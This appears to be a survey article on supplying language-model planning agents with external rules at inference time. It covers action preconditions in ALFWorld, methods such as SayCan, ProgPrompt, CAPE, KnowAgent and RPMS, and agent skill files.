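# Giving Language-Model Agents External Rules at Inference Time: Retrieval, Rule-Guided Action Selection and Executable Plans

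## Planning agents, actions and what makes a plan executable

A planning agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads an observation, chooses an action and receives the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends or the agent reaches its step limit. Developers use these agents for tasks such as doing chores in a simulated household or changing a customer's flight booking. Their plans are fluent but often include actions that the environment (the program or machine that carries them out) will not accept, such as heating an apple that the agent is not holding.

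One remedy is to add outside knowledge to the model's prompt at inference time (while the model is running), without changing its weights. In rule injection, this knowledge is a set of hand-written rules about actions. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), it is text that a search program fetches from a store. Other remedies let the agent learn its rules from experience, train the rules into the model, or use code to block forbidden actions. To compare these remedies, one needs a fairly exact idea of what an action requires and what it means for a plan to work.

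### The agent loop

Each turn of the loop starts with an observation in text. The model may then write out its reasoning before writing an action in a fixed format, such as "take apple 1 from countertop 1". The environment carries out the action or rejects it, and its response becomes the next observation. ReAct, a 2022 prompting method that many later systems use as their baseline, is this loop with the reasoning written out. The reasoning step can greatly improve results. In *Code Models are Zero-shot Precondition Reasoners* (Logeswaran, Sohn and colleagues, 2023), an agent using a 16-billion-parameter code model completed 44% of household tasks with the reasoning step and 6% without it.

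The choice of action is a draw from a probability distribution:

aₜ ∼ π(a | g, hₜ, kₜ; θ)

Here g is the goal, hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ) is the history of observations and actions up to step t, kₜ is any text added from outside, and θ is the model's weights. Logeswaran and colleagues write almost the same expression, with example runs and a list of preconditions in place of kₜ. Rule injection and RAG change kₜ, while training changes θ. Added text shifts probability from some actions to others. For example, a rule against heating an apple that is not in hand could cut the chance of that mistake from 30% to 1%, but nothing in the formula makes the chance zero. A developer who needs it to be zero must add a guard, which is code that checks the action after the model has chosen it and before the environment receives it.

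### Preconditions and effects

In classical planning, the older branch of AI in which programs search for sequences of actions, a state is a set of facts. An action has a precondition, the facts that must hold before it, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. This standard account goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971. Linköping University's *Classical Planning Problems and PDDL* (2019) defines preconditions and effects as sets of literals, where a literal is a fact or its negation.

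In the simplest version, where preconditions contain only positive facts, action a is applicable in state s when pre(a) ⊆ s. The next state is then

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) holds the facts that the action removes and add(a) those it adds. A plan a₁, …, aₙ is executable from the starting state if every action in it is applicable in the state that the earlier actions have produced. It solves the task if the goal facts also hold at the end. On this definition no plan can solve a task without being executable. The agent loop breaks that link, because a rejected action leaves the state as it was and the agent simply goes on to the next one.

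Planners mostly take problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, which *PDDL* (1998) set out for a planning competition held that year. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) explains the language's two files with a delivery example. The domain file defines the kinds of object, the possible relations between them and the available actions, such as driving a truck between connected cities. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state (a truck in Paris with a package) and the goal (the package in London). A validation program can use both files to check any plan without human judgement. Most planning agents get English text instead of these files, and an action's preconditions stay hidden in the environment's code until the action fails.

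### A hot apple in the fridge

Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built *ALFWorld*, a text-based household environment, as a companion to a visual simulator. PDDL defines the rules of each game, but the agent reads and writes English. One task is "put a hot apple in fridge", which relies mainly on three actions.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| take apple from countertop | agent at the countertop; apple there; hand empty (for a cabinet or fridge: door open) | agent holds the apple |
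| heat apple with microwave | agent at the microwave; agent holds the apple | apple is hot and still in the hand |
| put apple in fridge | agent at the fridge; fridge open; agent holds the apple | apple in the fridge; hand empty |

The table merges three published accounts, which differ slightly on details that anyone writing rules for an agent has to settle. Logeswaran and colleagues converted the benchmark's own PDDL into Python checks, which require an empty hand for "take" but do not mention an open door. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) contains a prompt for simulating ALFWorld with a language model, which requires an open door for "take" but not an empty hand. Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *RPMS*, list both conditions for "take" but omit the open door for "put".

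All three accounts require the agent to hold the apple while heating it, and none requires the microwave to be open. A person might sensibly propose this plan: go to the countertop, take the apple, go to the microwave, open it, put the apple in, close it, heat the apple, open the microwave, take the apple out, go to the fridge, open it, put the apple in. Eleven of these twelve actions succeed. "Heat" fails because the apple is in the microwave instead of the agent's hand, so the plan ends with a cold apple in the fridge. A shorter plan runs from start to finish: go to the countertop, take the apple, go to the microwave, heat the apple, go to the fridge, open it, put the apple in.

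It is also easy to make this mistake when writing a rule. *KnowAgent* (2024) gives its agent ordering rules for this kind of task, and one of them requires the object to be in or on the appliance before the agent heats it. According to the three accounts above, the single text command has no such requirement. The requirement does hold in a real kitchen and in the visual simulator, where "heat" stands for several smaller movements, including placing the object in the microwave.

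When the environment rejects an action, it returns only "Nothing happens", which Shridhar and colleagues use both for failed actions and for actions that change nothing. An agent therefore gets the same message whether it is in the wrong place, has a full hand or has misspelt an object.

### Four measures of a run

Executability is the share of actions, or of whole plans, that the environment accepts. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) count a plan as executable if it contains only allowed actions and recognisable objects and no step breaks a precondition. They found that large models produced sensible plans, but most of these were not executable. They also point out that a program for wandering around the house would score highly on executability but accomplish nothing. Success rate instead measures the share of tasks in which the agent reaches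 the goal within the step limit.

A partial-credit score counts the goal conditions a plan meets, even if it doesn't complete the task. Shridhar and colleagues divide "put a hot potato on the countertop" into three goal conditions: some object is hot, a potato is on the countertop, and a hot potato is on the countertop. By the same division, the twelve-step apple plan scores one third because it puts a cold apple in the right place. The partial-credit score can be much higher than the success rate. In unfamiliar rooms of the visual simulator, Shridhar and colleagues' trained agent completed 16% of the heat-and-place tasks but met 39% of the goal conditions. The two scores can also be close. In simple, unchanging household scenes, *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.2% success and 89.4% of goal conditions met for its own system, compared with 55.4% and 69.2% for the weakest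 system tested.

A rule's violation rate is the share of episodes in which the agent breaks that rule at least once. The environment may neither enforce the rule nor score the agent on it.

An invented ten-step episode shows how far these measures can part.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | take apple 1 from countertop 1 | rejected: agent not at the countertop |
| 2 | go to countertop 1 | accepted |
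| 3 | take apple 1 from countertop 1 | accepted |
| 4 | heat apple 1 with microwave 1 | rejected: agent not at the microwave |
| 5 | go to microwave 1 | accepted |
| 6 | heat apple 1 with microwave 1 | accepted |
| 7 | put apple 1 in fridge 1 | rejected: agent not at the fridge |
| 8 | go to fridge 1 | accepted |
| 9 | open fridge 1 | accepted |
| 10 | put apple 1 in fridge 1 | accepted: goal reached |

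The episode is a success with full partial credit. Its executability is 70% counted by action but zero counted by whole plan, since the ten actions in sequence are not an executable plan. The twelve-step plan failed, although 92% of its actions went through. Suppose the owner of the kitchen also wants the agent to look inside the microwave before heating anything. The agent broke that rule at step 6, and the environment still accepted the action.

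Real runs look much the same. Yuan and colleagues print a run in which an agent with a rule manual in its prompt completed the apple task in ten steps. The agent tried to open the fridge from the middle of the room, got "Nothing happens", concluded that the fridge must already be open, and tried to take an apple out of it, which also failed. It then found an apple on the countertop and completed the task.

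The measures can differ just as clearly across many tasks. Logeswaran and colleagues added a filter that redraws the agent's action until it passes a precondition check or the attempts run out. With the filter, 96% of actions were compatible with the true preconditions, whether or not the agent reasoned in writing first. But the agent completed 48% of the tasks when it reasoned first and only 23% when it didn't. The 96% may be slightly too high, because in the run printed in the paper, an object the agent has seen still counts as visible after the agent walks away from it.

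Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per action or per plan. If the environment accepts each action with 95% probability, independently of the others, a ten-step plan runs without a rejection only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, the chance of at least one violation over fifty steps is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40). Real errors are not independent, since an agent that has just failed tends to repeat the same action, so these figures only indicate how quickly small error rates add up.

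### What the benchmarks count as success

Four benchmarks recur in this literature, and each defines success differently.

ALFWorld has six types of household task, and its usual test set has 134 tasks in rooms the agent has not seen before. The agent succeeds at a task if it achieves the whole goal within the step limit, which is often fifty steps.

ScienceWorld is a ten-room text simulation in which agents carry out school science experiments, such as boiling water. It scores progress from 0 to 100, but focusing on the wrong object ends the episode with a score of −100.

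WebShop is a simulated shopping site with more than a million real products. The agent must find and buy an item that fits a written request. The purchase gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well its attributes, options and price match the request, and only a score of 1 counts as success.

In the tau-bench family of benchmarks, the model acts as a customer-service agent that talks to a simulated customer, changes records through software tools and must follow a written company policy. The original version counts a run as successful if the final database is correct and the customer has received the required information, so an agent can break the policy and still pass if the breach affects neither the final database nor the delivery of that information.

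### Four kinds of rule

Rules of action semantics describe when an action is possible and what it does, such as "heating leaves the apple in the hand". The environment determines both, so a rule is either right or wrong, and a few test actions will usually show which.

Ordering constraints state which actions must come before others. They are often shorthand for preconditions. For example, an agent must take an apple before heating it because heating requires holding it. The shorthand leaves out the condition that explains the order. "Open before you take" applies to a closed cabinet but not to a countertop, so *KnowAgent* has to add a sentence to its chain of actions explaining that opening applies to closed receptacles.

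Task procedures are advice about how to get a job done. Yuan and colleagues give their agent the sequence "find, take, go to the tool, transform, go to the destination, place", and advise it to check open surfaces before closed containers. An agent that searches every drawer first will not have its actions rejected for doing so, but it will use up its steps.

Organisational policies specify what the agent's operator permits. A travel company may require the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking, even though the booking tool accepts changes without it. In a borderline case from their dialogue experiments, Logeswaran and colleagues hand-wrote a precondition that the user must have agreed before the agent buys a bus ticket. The purchase does not depend on that agreement in the way that heating an apple depends on holding it. A developer can turn the policy into action semantics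 by changing the tool so that it rejects the purchase unless the user has agreed.

Which metric improves therefore depends on the kind of rule. Better knowledge of action semantics should raise executability. A good procedure may raise the success rate without changing executability. Following a policy may improve only the violation rate, and can even lower the success rate if the policy forbids the easy way to reach the goal.

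### How retrieval adds text to the prompt

A short list of rules fits into every prompt, but a large manual or thousands of records of earlier attempts may not, so RAG selects which parts to include. The developer first divides the material into entries and stores them, usually with an embedding for each, which is a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. At run time, the system forms a query, for instance from the goal or the latest observation, and embeds it in the same way. It then ranks the entries by their similarity to the query, commonly using the cosine of the angle between the two lists, q·d / (‖q‖‖d‖), and inserts the top few into the prompt, where they become part of kₜ.

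Huang and colleagues used a simple case of this. They stored 204 household tasks with worked plans, searched them using the name of the new task, and put the single most similar example into the prompt. For "Apply lotion", the program picked "Shave". The ranking compares wording and meaning but does not check whether an example suits the agent's present situation, so an example that begins with an apple already in hand can rank first when the agent's hand is empty.

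## Early methods for keeping generated actions within what the environment allows

The example search that Huang and colleagues used was part of a larger method for making plans executable, which they published in January 2022. Three other teams published methods by the end of that year. The four methods apply the constraint at different points: to the model's text after it is written, to the scores used to choose between actions, in the prompt, or through an error message after an action fails. SayCan, which uses scores, ran on a real kitchen robot. The others mainly used VirtualHome, a household simulator whose commands combine a verb with one or more objects, such as "open fridge".

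### Matching free text to the nearest command

A language model can write anything, but the simulator accepts only fixed commands. Huang and colleagues give the examples of "microwave the chocolate milk", which corresponds to no single command, and "open TV", which should be "switch on TV". VirtualHome had 47,522 allowed commands, and a second, smaller language model computed an embedding for each of them in advance. The program then builds a plan one step at a time:

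1. The planning model receives an example task with its plan, the name of the new task and the steps chosen so far.
2. It writes several candidate phrases for the next step.
3. The program embeds each phrase and gives every pairing of a phrase with a command the score C + β·P. C is the cosine similarity between the phrase and the command, P is the average log-probability of the phrase under the planning model, and β is a weight.
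4. The command with the highest score goes into the plan. It also goes into the prompt in place of the model's own phrase, so the model continues from a step that the simulator recognises.

The plan ends when more than half of the candidate phrases are empty or the best score falls below a threshold.

With Codex, a 12-billion-parameter code model, this procedure raised the share of executable plans from 18% to 79%. But human judges, who decided whether each plan would complete its task, accepted 55% of the new plans, compared with 65% of the free-text ones. With the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the executable share rose from 8% to 73%, and the share the judges accepted fell from 78% to 66%. Plans that people had written with the simulator's commands were all executable, and the judges accepted 70% of them.

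Huang and colleagues found two main causes for the drop. Some phrases combine several actions, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and the nearest single command loses part of the meaning. Other plans stopped too early because no command was close enough to the model's wording, sometimes because the simulator lacked the necessary action. GPT-3's plans shrank from 9.7 steps to 7.4 on average. A shorter plan has fewer preconditions to violate, so some of GPT-3's gain may come from missing steps. Shorter plans can't explain the gain for Codex, whose plans stayed at about seven steps.

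The matching procedure checks that each step uses an allowed command, but it does not check the state of the house. "Grab milk" is allowed even when the fridge is closed. Any improvement in meeting preconditions must therefore come from the example plan and the steps already in the prompt. When Huang and colleagues used a fixed example instead of retrieving a similar one, Codex's executability fell from 79% to 51%. It fell to 55% when they matched the steps only after the model had written the whole plan, and to 31% without any matching. Logeswaran and colleagues' 2023 precondition filter also acts after generation, but it checks each action against the current state.

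### Weighting each skill by its chance of success

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, introduced SayCan, a system for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the apple". Instead of writing a plan, the language model gives the probability of each description as the next step. A separate function, called an affordance function, estimates the probability that the robot would succeed at the skill from its present state. SayCan multiplies the two and picks the skill with the largest product:

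π* = argmax over π of p(ℓ_π | i) · p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)

Here i is the instruction together with the steps taken so far, ℓ_π is the description of skill π, s is the current state and c_π is the event that the skill succeeds. The robot carries out the chosen skill, the program adds the skill's description to the prompt, and the process repeats until "done" has the highest product.

For picking things up, the estimate comes from reinforcement learning, in which a robot practises and receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. A function trained to predict that reward therefore estimates the probability of success. The raw values needed rescaling before they could serve as probabilities, so Ahn and colleagues set values of 0.2 or less to 0, set values of 0.5 or more to 1, and scaled the values in between linearly. For example, a raw value of 0.23 becomes 0.10.

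Suppose someone asks a robot for an apple, but the robot is too far away to reach it, so "pick up the apple" has a raw value of 0.23. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Skill | Language model's probability | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the apple | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| find an apple | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| go to the table | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 |

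The language model scores picking up the apple higher than finding it, but SayCan sends the robot to find it first. If the model had given 0.90 to picking up and only 0.06 to finding, multiplying each score by the skill's estimated chance of success would give 0.090 and 0.054, and the robot would grasp at an apple it cannot reach. Multiplication makes an impossible skill less likely to be chosen, but excludes it only if the estimate is exactly zero.

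Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. In a mock kitchen, human raters judged that SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions, and the robot completed 74%. In the real kitchen, the rates were 81% and 60%. Without the affordance estimates, PaLM planned correctly for 67% of the instructions. A version that generated steps as free text and then matched them to the nearest skills, much like Huang and colleagues' method, planned correctly for 74%.

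The affordance estimates raised the share of correct plans most where the right plan depended on the robot's situation. Eleven instructions tested this, such as asking the robot to put a can on the counter when it was already holding the can. SayCan planned seven of them correctly (64%), compared with 18% without affordances and 36% with nearest-skill matching. On fifteen instructions that spelled out what to do, SayCan scored 93% with or without affordances, and nearest-skill matching scored 100%. The groups are small, but the pattern is what one would expect from adding information about the current state. The estimates also helped a weaker model more. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) reports that they raised correct planning from 38% to 70% with FLAN, a smaller model, a gain of 32 points compared with 17 for PaLM.

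SayCan needs an estimate for every skill, but Ahn and colleagues did not learn all of these estimates. They based the one for moving to a place on distance. They fixed the one for "put down" at 1 because the language model already placed that step after picking something up. SayCan therefore relied on the language model alone to ensure that the robot was holding an object before placing it. It also had no way to give the language model feedback when a skill failed despite a high estimate. Inner Monologue, a follow-up system, added this.

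### Writing actions, objects and checks into the prompt

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) gave the model the available actions and objects before it started to plan. The prompt looks like a Python program. It begins with an import line that names the actions, followed by a list of the objects in the house and usually three complete example plans. It ends with the name of a new function, such as "microwave_salmon", and the model writes the body of that function as its plan. Because the allowed actions and objects are already in the prompt, ProgPrompt doesn't need to match the model's output to commands afterwards.

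The example plans also contain comments and precondition checks. A comment names the next subgoal, such as "grab salmon". A check tests a condition and includes a corrective action in case the condition is false. For instance, before putting the salmon in the microwave, the plan checks that the agent is holding the salmon and is close to the microwave, and that the microwave is open. If the microwave is closed, the plan opens it.

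The model has no full list of preconditions, so it infers from the examples which checks to write and sometimes leaves out one that it needs. Singh and colleagues describe plans that found an object in a cabinet but did not open the cabinet to take it. While a plan runs, a language model also decides whether each check passes, using a text description of the relevant objects, and it can make mistakes here too.

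Singh and colleagues ran ten household tasks five times each with GPT-3, and removed parts of the prompt to see what each contributed.

| Method | Success rate | Executability | Goal conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ProgPrompt | 34% | 84% | 65% |
| Without checks | 28% | 82% | 56% |
| Without comments | 30% | 65% | 58% |
| Without either | 18% | 68% | 42% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 0% | 45% | 21% |

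The full prompt did even better with Codex, at 40% success and 90% executability. In two other houses, using GPT-3, it reached 56% success and 85% executability.

The checks are the part of the prompt closest to explicit rules about preconditions, yet they barely changed executability. Adding them raised it by two points when the prompt had comments and lowered it by three when it did not. They raised the success rate more, by six points with comments and twelve without. When the checks were present, the comments added 19 points to executability, although they contain no information about what the environment allows. Ten tasks are too few to be conclusive, and the full prompt's success rate had a spread of eight points between runs. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a written precondition will mainly improve executability.

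These executability figures count single actions, while Huang and colleagues counted whole plans, so ProgPrompt's 84% and their 79% are not comparable. Executable actions also don't guarantee success. Every action in the plans for "make toast" was executable, but no run succeeded. The scoring may be partly responsible, because it accepts only one final state for each task. For example, an agent fails if it heats the salmon but puts it on a different surface from the one in the recorded solution. "Throw away apple" succeeded every time, perhaps helped by an example plan for throwing away a lime.

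Yuan and colleagues, whose own system puts a rule manual in the prompt, cite SayCan and ProgPrompt as systems that use domain-specific rules to constrain generation. This describes ProgPrompt's checks reasonably well, although they appear inside example plans and not as general statements. It doesn't fit SayCan, whose prompt contains 17 worked examples and no rules. SayCan's program applies the constraint after the language model has scored the skills, by multiplying each score by another number. Yuan and colleagues correctly describe SayCan as affordance scoring elsewhere in the paper. SayCan's success with the kitchen robot is therefore no evidence about whether a model follows a rule that it reads.

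### Telling the model which precondition failed

*CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) built on Huang and colleagues' method and analyzed its errors. Of 192 errors in VirtualHome, 51% occurred because the agent was not holding the object it needed, and 11% because it was sitting down. Matching text to commands can't fix either problem, since the commands are valid.

CAPE keeps the matching procedure and adds a repair step. Developers write the preconditions of each type of action in code, and the program checks them against the state of the environment when the model proposes an action. If a precondition is false, the program sends the model a new prompt with the task, the steps so far and an error message about that precondition. The model then proposes a corrective action. It does not receive the full list of preconditions.

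For example, in a run of the task "Listen to Music", the agent sits on the couch and touches the remote control, and the model then proposes finding the television. The resulting error message is that the agent is not near the television, so the model proposes walking to it. The next error message is that the agent is sitting, so the model proposes standing up. The agent then walks to the stereo, switches it on and picks up a CD.

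Raman and colleagues compared error messages of varying detail. The shortest contained only "Task Failed". A longer one named the failed action and object, and the most detailed gave the cause, such as "I don't have the pot". Some versions also showed the model three earlier errors with their corrections. As a control, a resampling method tried the model's other candidate actions without any error message. The tests covered 100 tasks in seven simulated houses, and human judges rated the plans for half of them.

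| Method | Executable plans | Judged correct | Corrections per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' method | 72.5% | 38.2% | – |
| Resampling | 76.4% | 38.9% | 7.7 |
| SayCan with perfect affordances | 100% | 28.9% | – |
| CAPE, "Task Failed" only | 97.6% | 41.1% | 1.1 |
| CAPE, failed action named | 97.9% | 42.2% | 0.9 |
| CAPE, cause given | 98.3% | 42.6% | 0.7 |
| CAPE, cause and three examples | 98.6% | 47.0% | 0.9 |

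A further version changed how the program scored matches between text and commands. It had the highest judged correctness, 49.6%, with 96.3% executability.

The bare message "Task Failed" produced nearly all of the rise in executability. Adding the cause of the error contributed less than a point but made repairs more efficient. Raman and colleagues counted an error as resolved if the plan reached the next step before another error occurred. Resampling left 5,168 errors unresolved, compared with 553 for the bare message and 292 for the message with a cause. Only the version with a cause and three examples, using the original scoring, resolved more errors than it left unresolved (396 against 225).

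Including the cause mattered more on a physical robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot with one arm. Across six tasks in two rooms, 75% of plans were executable with the bare message and 100% with the cause. Judged correctness rose from 18% to 32%, and to 45% with the three examples. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only twelve combinations of task and room, so 75% means nine plans.

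CAPE's executability figures are for plans after repair. The model still proposes actions that break preconditions, but the program replaces them before they become part of the final plan. An executable repair may not help with the task. In "Prepare pot of boiling water", the model switched on the stove and tried to put the pot on it. When told that it did not have the pot, the model proposed "Find pot", and the plan ended with the stove on and the pot not on it.

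SayCan is an extreme case in the same table, with every plan executable but fewer than a third correct. Raman and colleagues attribute this to SayCan narrowing the available choices. Suppose the agent is sitting and the model proposes walking to the television. The affordance check rules out walking, but the model receives no feedback that sitting is the problem. "Stand up" is allowed, but the model may give it a low probability because it has little obvious connection with watching television. SayCan then selects a different allowed action, and the plan moves away from the task.

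The version of SayCan that Raman and colleagues tested differed from the original kitchen robot's. VirtualHome has more than 50,000 combinations of action and object, too many to score at every step, so they scored at most 1,500. They also replaced the learned estimates with the simulator's own precondition checks. The result is therefore better evidence about strict filtering in a large environment than about the original robot. It suggests that blocking impossible actions is not enough if the model can't tell how to make them possible.

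### The choice left open

*CAPE* appeared at a workshop in 2022 and at a major robotics conference in 2024. By then developers had several ways to restrict a model's actions, but none of these four studies had tested the simplest one, listing the preconditions in the prompt before the model acts. That left developers to choose between stating a rule such as "hold the apple before heating it" in every prompt (as Yuan and colleagues later did), retrieving it when it seems relevant, having the agent or the model learn it, and enforcing it in code (as modern guards do).

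## The case for hand-written rules in the prompt

The most direct option is for a person to write the rules once and for a program to put them in the prompt before the model chooses each action. Supporters think agents fail mainly because they don't know how their environment works. Someone who does know can write it down quickly, and the text works with any model and is easy to read and correct.

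### What reasoning cannot supply

An action's preconditions and effects are often conventions of the software, so a model can't work them out from common sense. In ALFWorld, for example, common sense about microwaves leads to the wrong plan for heating an apple, and Yuan and colleagues call this a frequent source of errors. They also argue that one such error leads to another, because an agent that is told only "Nothing happens" may misjudge the state of the house and act on that mistake. A one-line rule in the prompt could prevent the first error.

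Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) applies the argument to office work. It compares current agents to a mathematical genius who prepares a tax return from first principles. Most people would rather hire an experienced tax professional, who may be no cleverer but has the right expertise.

Writing the rules can take little work. *SAGE* (2026) describes a household planner whose hand-written action rules take up about 250 lines of code, which has to be more exact than English. The rules cover the simulator on which ALFWorld's visual version runs. Anthropic reports that people who aren't engineers can create and test their first skill file (a document of instructions for an agent) in under 30 minutes with the help of an interactive tool. However, the company's example skill files range from about 100 lines for writing status reports to more than 2,500 for analysing RNA sequencing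 data.

Among earlier methods, SayCan needed an estimate of success for every skill, and CAPE's program needed access to the true state of the environment. A written rule needs only text in the prompt, so a developer can use it with a model whose weights are private. Yuan and colleagues ran their system on two sizes of Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, and on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are private.

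The argument depends on agents failing because they lack facts. Yuan and colleagues infer from their experiments that missing knowledge about actions limits performance at least as much as poor reasoning does. If an agent already knows a rule but fails to apply it, adding it to the prompt should help much less.

### Rules about which action may follow which

*KnowAgent*, from 2024, is an early system of this kind. It defines action knowledge as a pair (E, R). E is the set of available actions, and R is a set of rules of the form aᵢ → aⱼ, each of which permits action aⱼ directly after action aᵢ. The simplest example comes from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The agent has four actions:

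- Search runs a web search on a topic.
- Retrieve fetches the first paragraph of the Wikipedia article on a named person, place or thing.
- Lookup returns the next sentence that contains a keyword, from the last passage the agent found.
- Finish gives the answer and ends the task.

The rules permit these transitions:

| Previous action | Permitted next actions |
|---|---|
| None (start of task) | Search, Retrieve |
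| Search | Search, Retrieve, Lookup, Finish |
| Retrieve | Search, Retrieve, Lookup, Finish |
| Lookup | Search, Retrieve, Lookup, Finish |
| Finish | None |

These rules exclude very little. The agent may not begin with Lookup or Finish, but after its first action it can choose any of the four actions until it finishes. Still, agents do make the excluded mistakes. One question in *KnowAgent* is which of two hospitals is the largest private one in Washington, D.C. A ReAct agent without the rules began with Lookup, got an error because it had no page to look in, and eventually answered "not possible". An agent with the rules searched for each hospital in turn and answered correctly.

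Transition rules, like other ordering constraints, don't account for the environment's state. They permit Lookup after any Search, even one that returned no passage to look in. In the household tasks, they permit "take" after "go to" even if the agent's hand is full or it has gone to the wrong cupboard.

To turn the rules into text, the prompt gives each one as a line of the form "Search: (Search, Retrieve, Lookup, Finish)" and then again as an English sentence. The whole prompt has four parts:

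1. An overview presents the permitted transitions and explains how to read them.
2. Definitions explain what each action does.
3. Instructions set out what the model must write at each step.
4. Worked examples show complete runs in this format.

At each step, the model first writes an action path, which lists every action it has taken since the start. It then writes a thought and an action, and the environment returns an observation. If Hₜ is everything written so far, Pₜ the path, Tₜ the thought and Aₜ the action, the probability of the model's output at step t is

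p(Pₜ | Hₜ) · p(Tₜ | Hₜ, Pₜ) · p(Aₜ | Hₜ, Pₜ, Tₜ)

The transition rules depend on the previous action, and the path puts that action directly before the model's next decision. By the third step of the hospital question, for example, the path contains the start and the two searches. But the model writes the path itself, so a copying error becomes part of the input for its next choice. The path also leaves out the observations, so it doesn't show whether a search succeeded.

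For ALFWorld, *KnowAgent* has a separate prompt for each of the six task types. Human experts wrote the rules with GPT-4's help. They gave it their knowledge of a task, removed redundant items from its draft list of actions and rules, and had it produce the final version from what was left. The full system also fine-tunes the model on its own successful runs, but the rules can be used without this step.

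### Rules combined with a record of the agent's situation

RPMS, which Yuan and colleagues published in March 2026, adds the information about the environment that transition rules lack. A program keeps a belief state with four parts: the agent's location, the object in its hand, which containers are open or closed, and where the agent last saw each object. The program updates this record at every step:

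bₜ = f(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The function f uses a set of text patterns to compute the new belief state from the old one, the last action and the latest observation. If the observation shows that "go to microwave 1" succeeded, the program sets the location to microwave 1. If it shows that the agent picked up apple 1, the program records apple 1 as the object in hand. The same text always produces the same update because f doesn't use a language model.

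Working through the update by hand for the later part of the apple run gives these values:

| Action | Location | In hand | Newly recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to countertop 1 | countertop 1 | nothing | two apples on countertop 1 |
| take apple 1 | countertop 1 | apple 1 | – |
| go to microwave 1 | microwave 1 | apple 1 | microwave closed |
| open microwave 1 | microwave 1 | apple 1 | microwave open, mug inside |
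| heat apple 1 | microwave 1 | apple 1 | – |
| go to fridge 1 | fridge 1 | apple 1 | fridge closed |

The belief state contains only what the rules need. The rule for "open", for instance, requires the agent to be at a closed container. Heating an object doesn't change the belief state, because Yuan and colleagues chose not to track whether an object is hot. Heat matters only for the final goal and is never a precondition of a later action.

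The rules themselves are in a text file with three tiers, from the most general to the most specific.

| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | searching, recovering from failures, keeping track of the situation | "If holding an object, complete current placement before searching for another." |
| Domain | procedures and likely locations for household tasks | "You examine the OBJECT, not the light source." |
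| Environment | what each command requires and does | "Single-step atomic action. Object stays in hand. Do NOT put object in microwave." |

The environment example comes from the entry for "heat", where "atomic" means that the command is one indivisible step. The full entry also gives the command's exact wording, preconditions and effects. It is close to a classical planner's description of an action, but it is written for a language model rather than a planning program.

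Each rule has a label, which the model sometimes cites in its reasoning. In the apple run, it cites one rule when it decides to check the countertops and another when it heats the apple without putting it down. A developer reading a failed run can look up the cited rule and edit it, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what caused its choice. People can also find problems by reading the file, including conflicts between rules that nobody could find by looking at a model's weights. For example, one universal rule is to check open surfaces before closed containers, but a domain rule's list of likely places for food begins with the fridge.

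To select rules, a program first matches the task description against templates. "Put a hot apple in fridge" becomes a goal type (heat and place), an object (apple) and a destination (fridge). The program then assembles

R_active = R_universal ∪ R_domain(goal type) ∪ R_environment

This is an exact lookup, although Yuan and colleagues call it rule retrieval. It uses no embeddings or similarity scores, so a rule for cleaning can't appear in a heating task merely because the wording is similar. However, someone must define the goal types in advance. For ScienceWorld, Yuan and colleagues sorted 26 tasks into four families, with 12 of the tasks in a single family for long procedures.

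The program then builds the prompt in this order:

1. general instructions and the list of commands
2. a worked example, in which an agent heats an egg
3. the active rules
4. the parsed goal
5. the belief state
6. any suitable records from the agent's episodic memory
7. the earlier actions and observations
8. the latest observation

The baseline agent gets the same prompt without items 3 to 6. These items add about 800 to 1,200 tokens (word fragments) to every step, or 40,000 to 60,000 over a fifty-step episode. The active rules depend only on the goal, so they stay the same throughout a task while the belief state changes. Putting the rules before the belief state can therefore reduce the cost, because many model providers charge less for text they have already processed, up to the first change in the prompt. The sample prompt that Yuan and colleagues print puts the belief state and the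 goal before the rules, which would lose this discount.

### Skill files and policy documents

Skill files apply the same idea to office work and coding. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the most widely known format in October 2025, and Anthropic published it as an open standard that December. A skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires this file to begin with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The description should explain what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions that follow can take any form. The folder may also contain programs, reference documents and templates.

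The format can hold household rules too. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (2026) includes a skill file for heating objects in ALFWorld. Its description limits it to cases where the agent is already holding an object that needs heating. The file lists the prerequisites (the object is in the agent's inventory and the house has a heating appliance), then the steps: go to the appliance, open it if it is closed, heat the object and check the response. This short file combines action semantics, an ordering constraint and a task procedure. The instruction to open the microwave is unnecessary in ALFWorld, but following it adds only one step.

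Office skills more often contain procedures and organisational policies. One of Anthropic's examples specifies the colours for the company's slides. Slide software accepts any colour, so this rule can make the slides acceptable to the company but doesn't affect whether the agent's actions can be executed. Other skills explain how to build a financial model or choose typography and animation for a web page.

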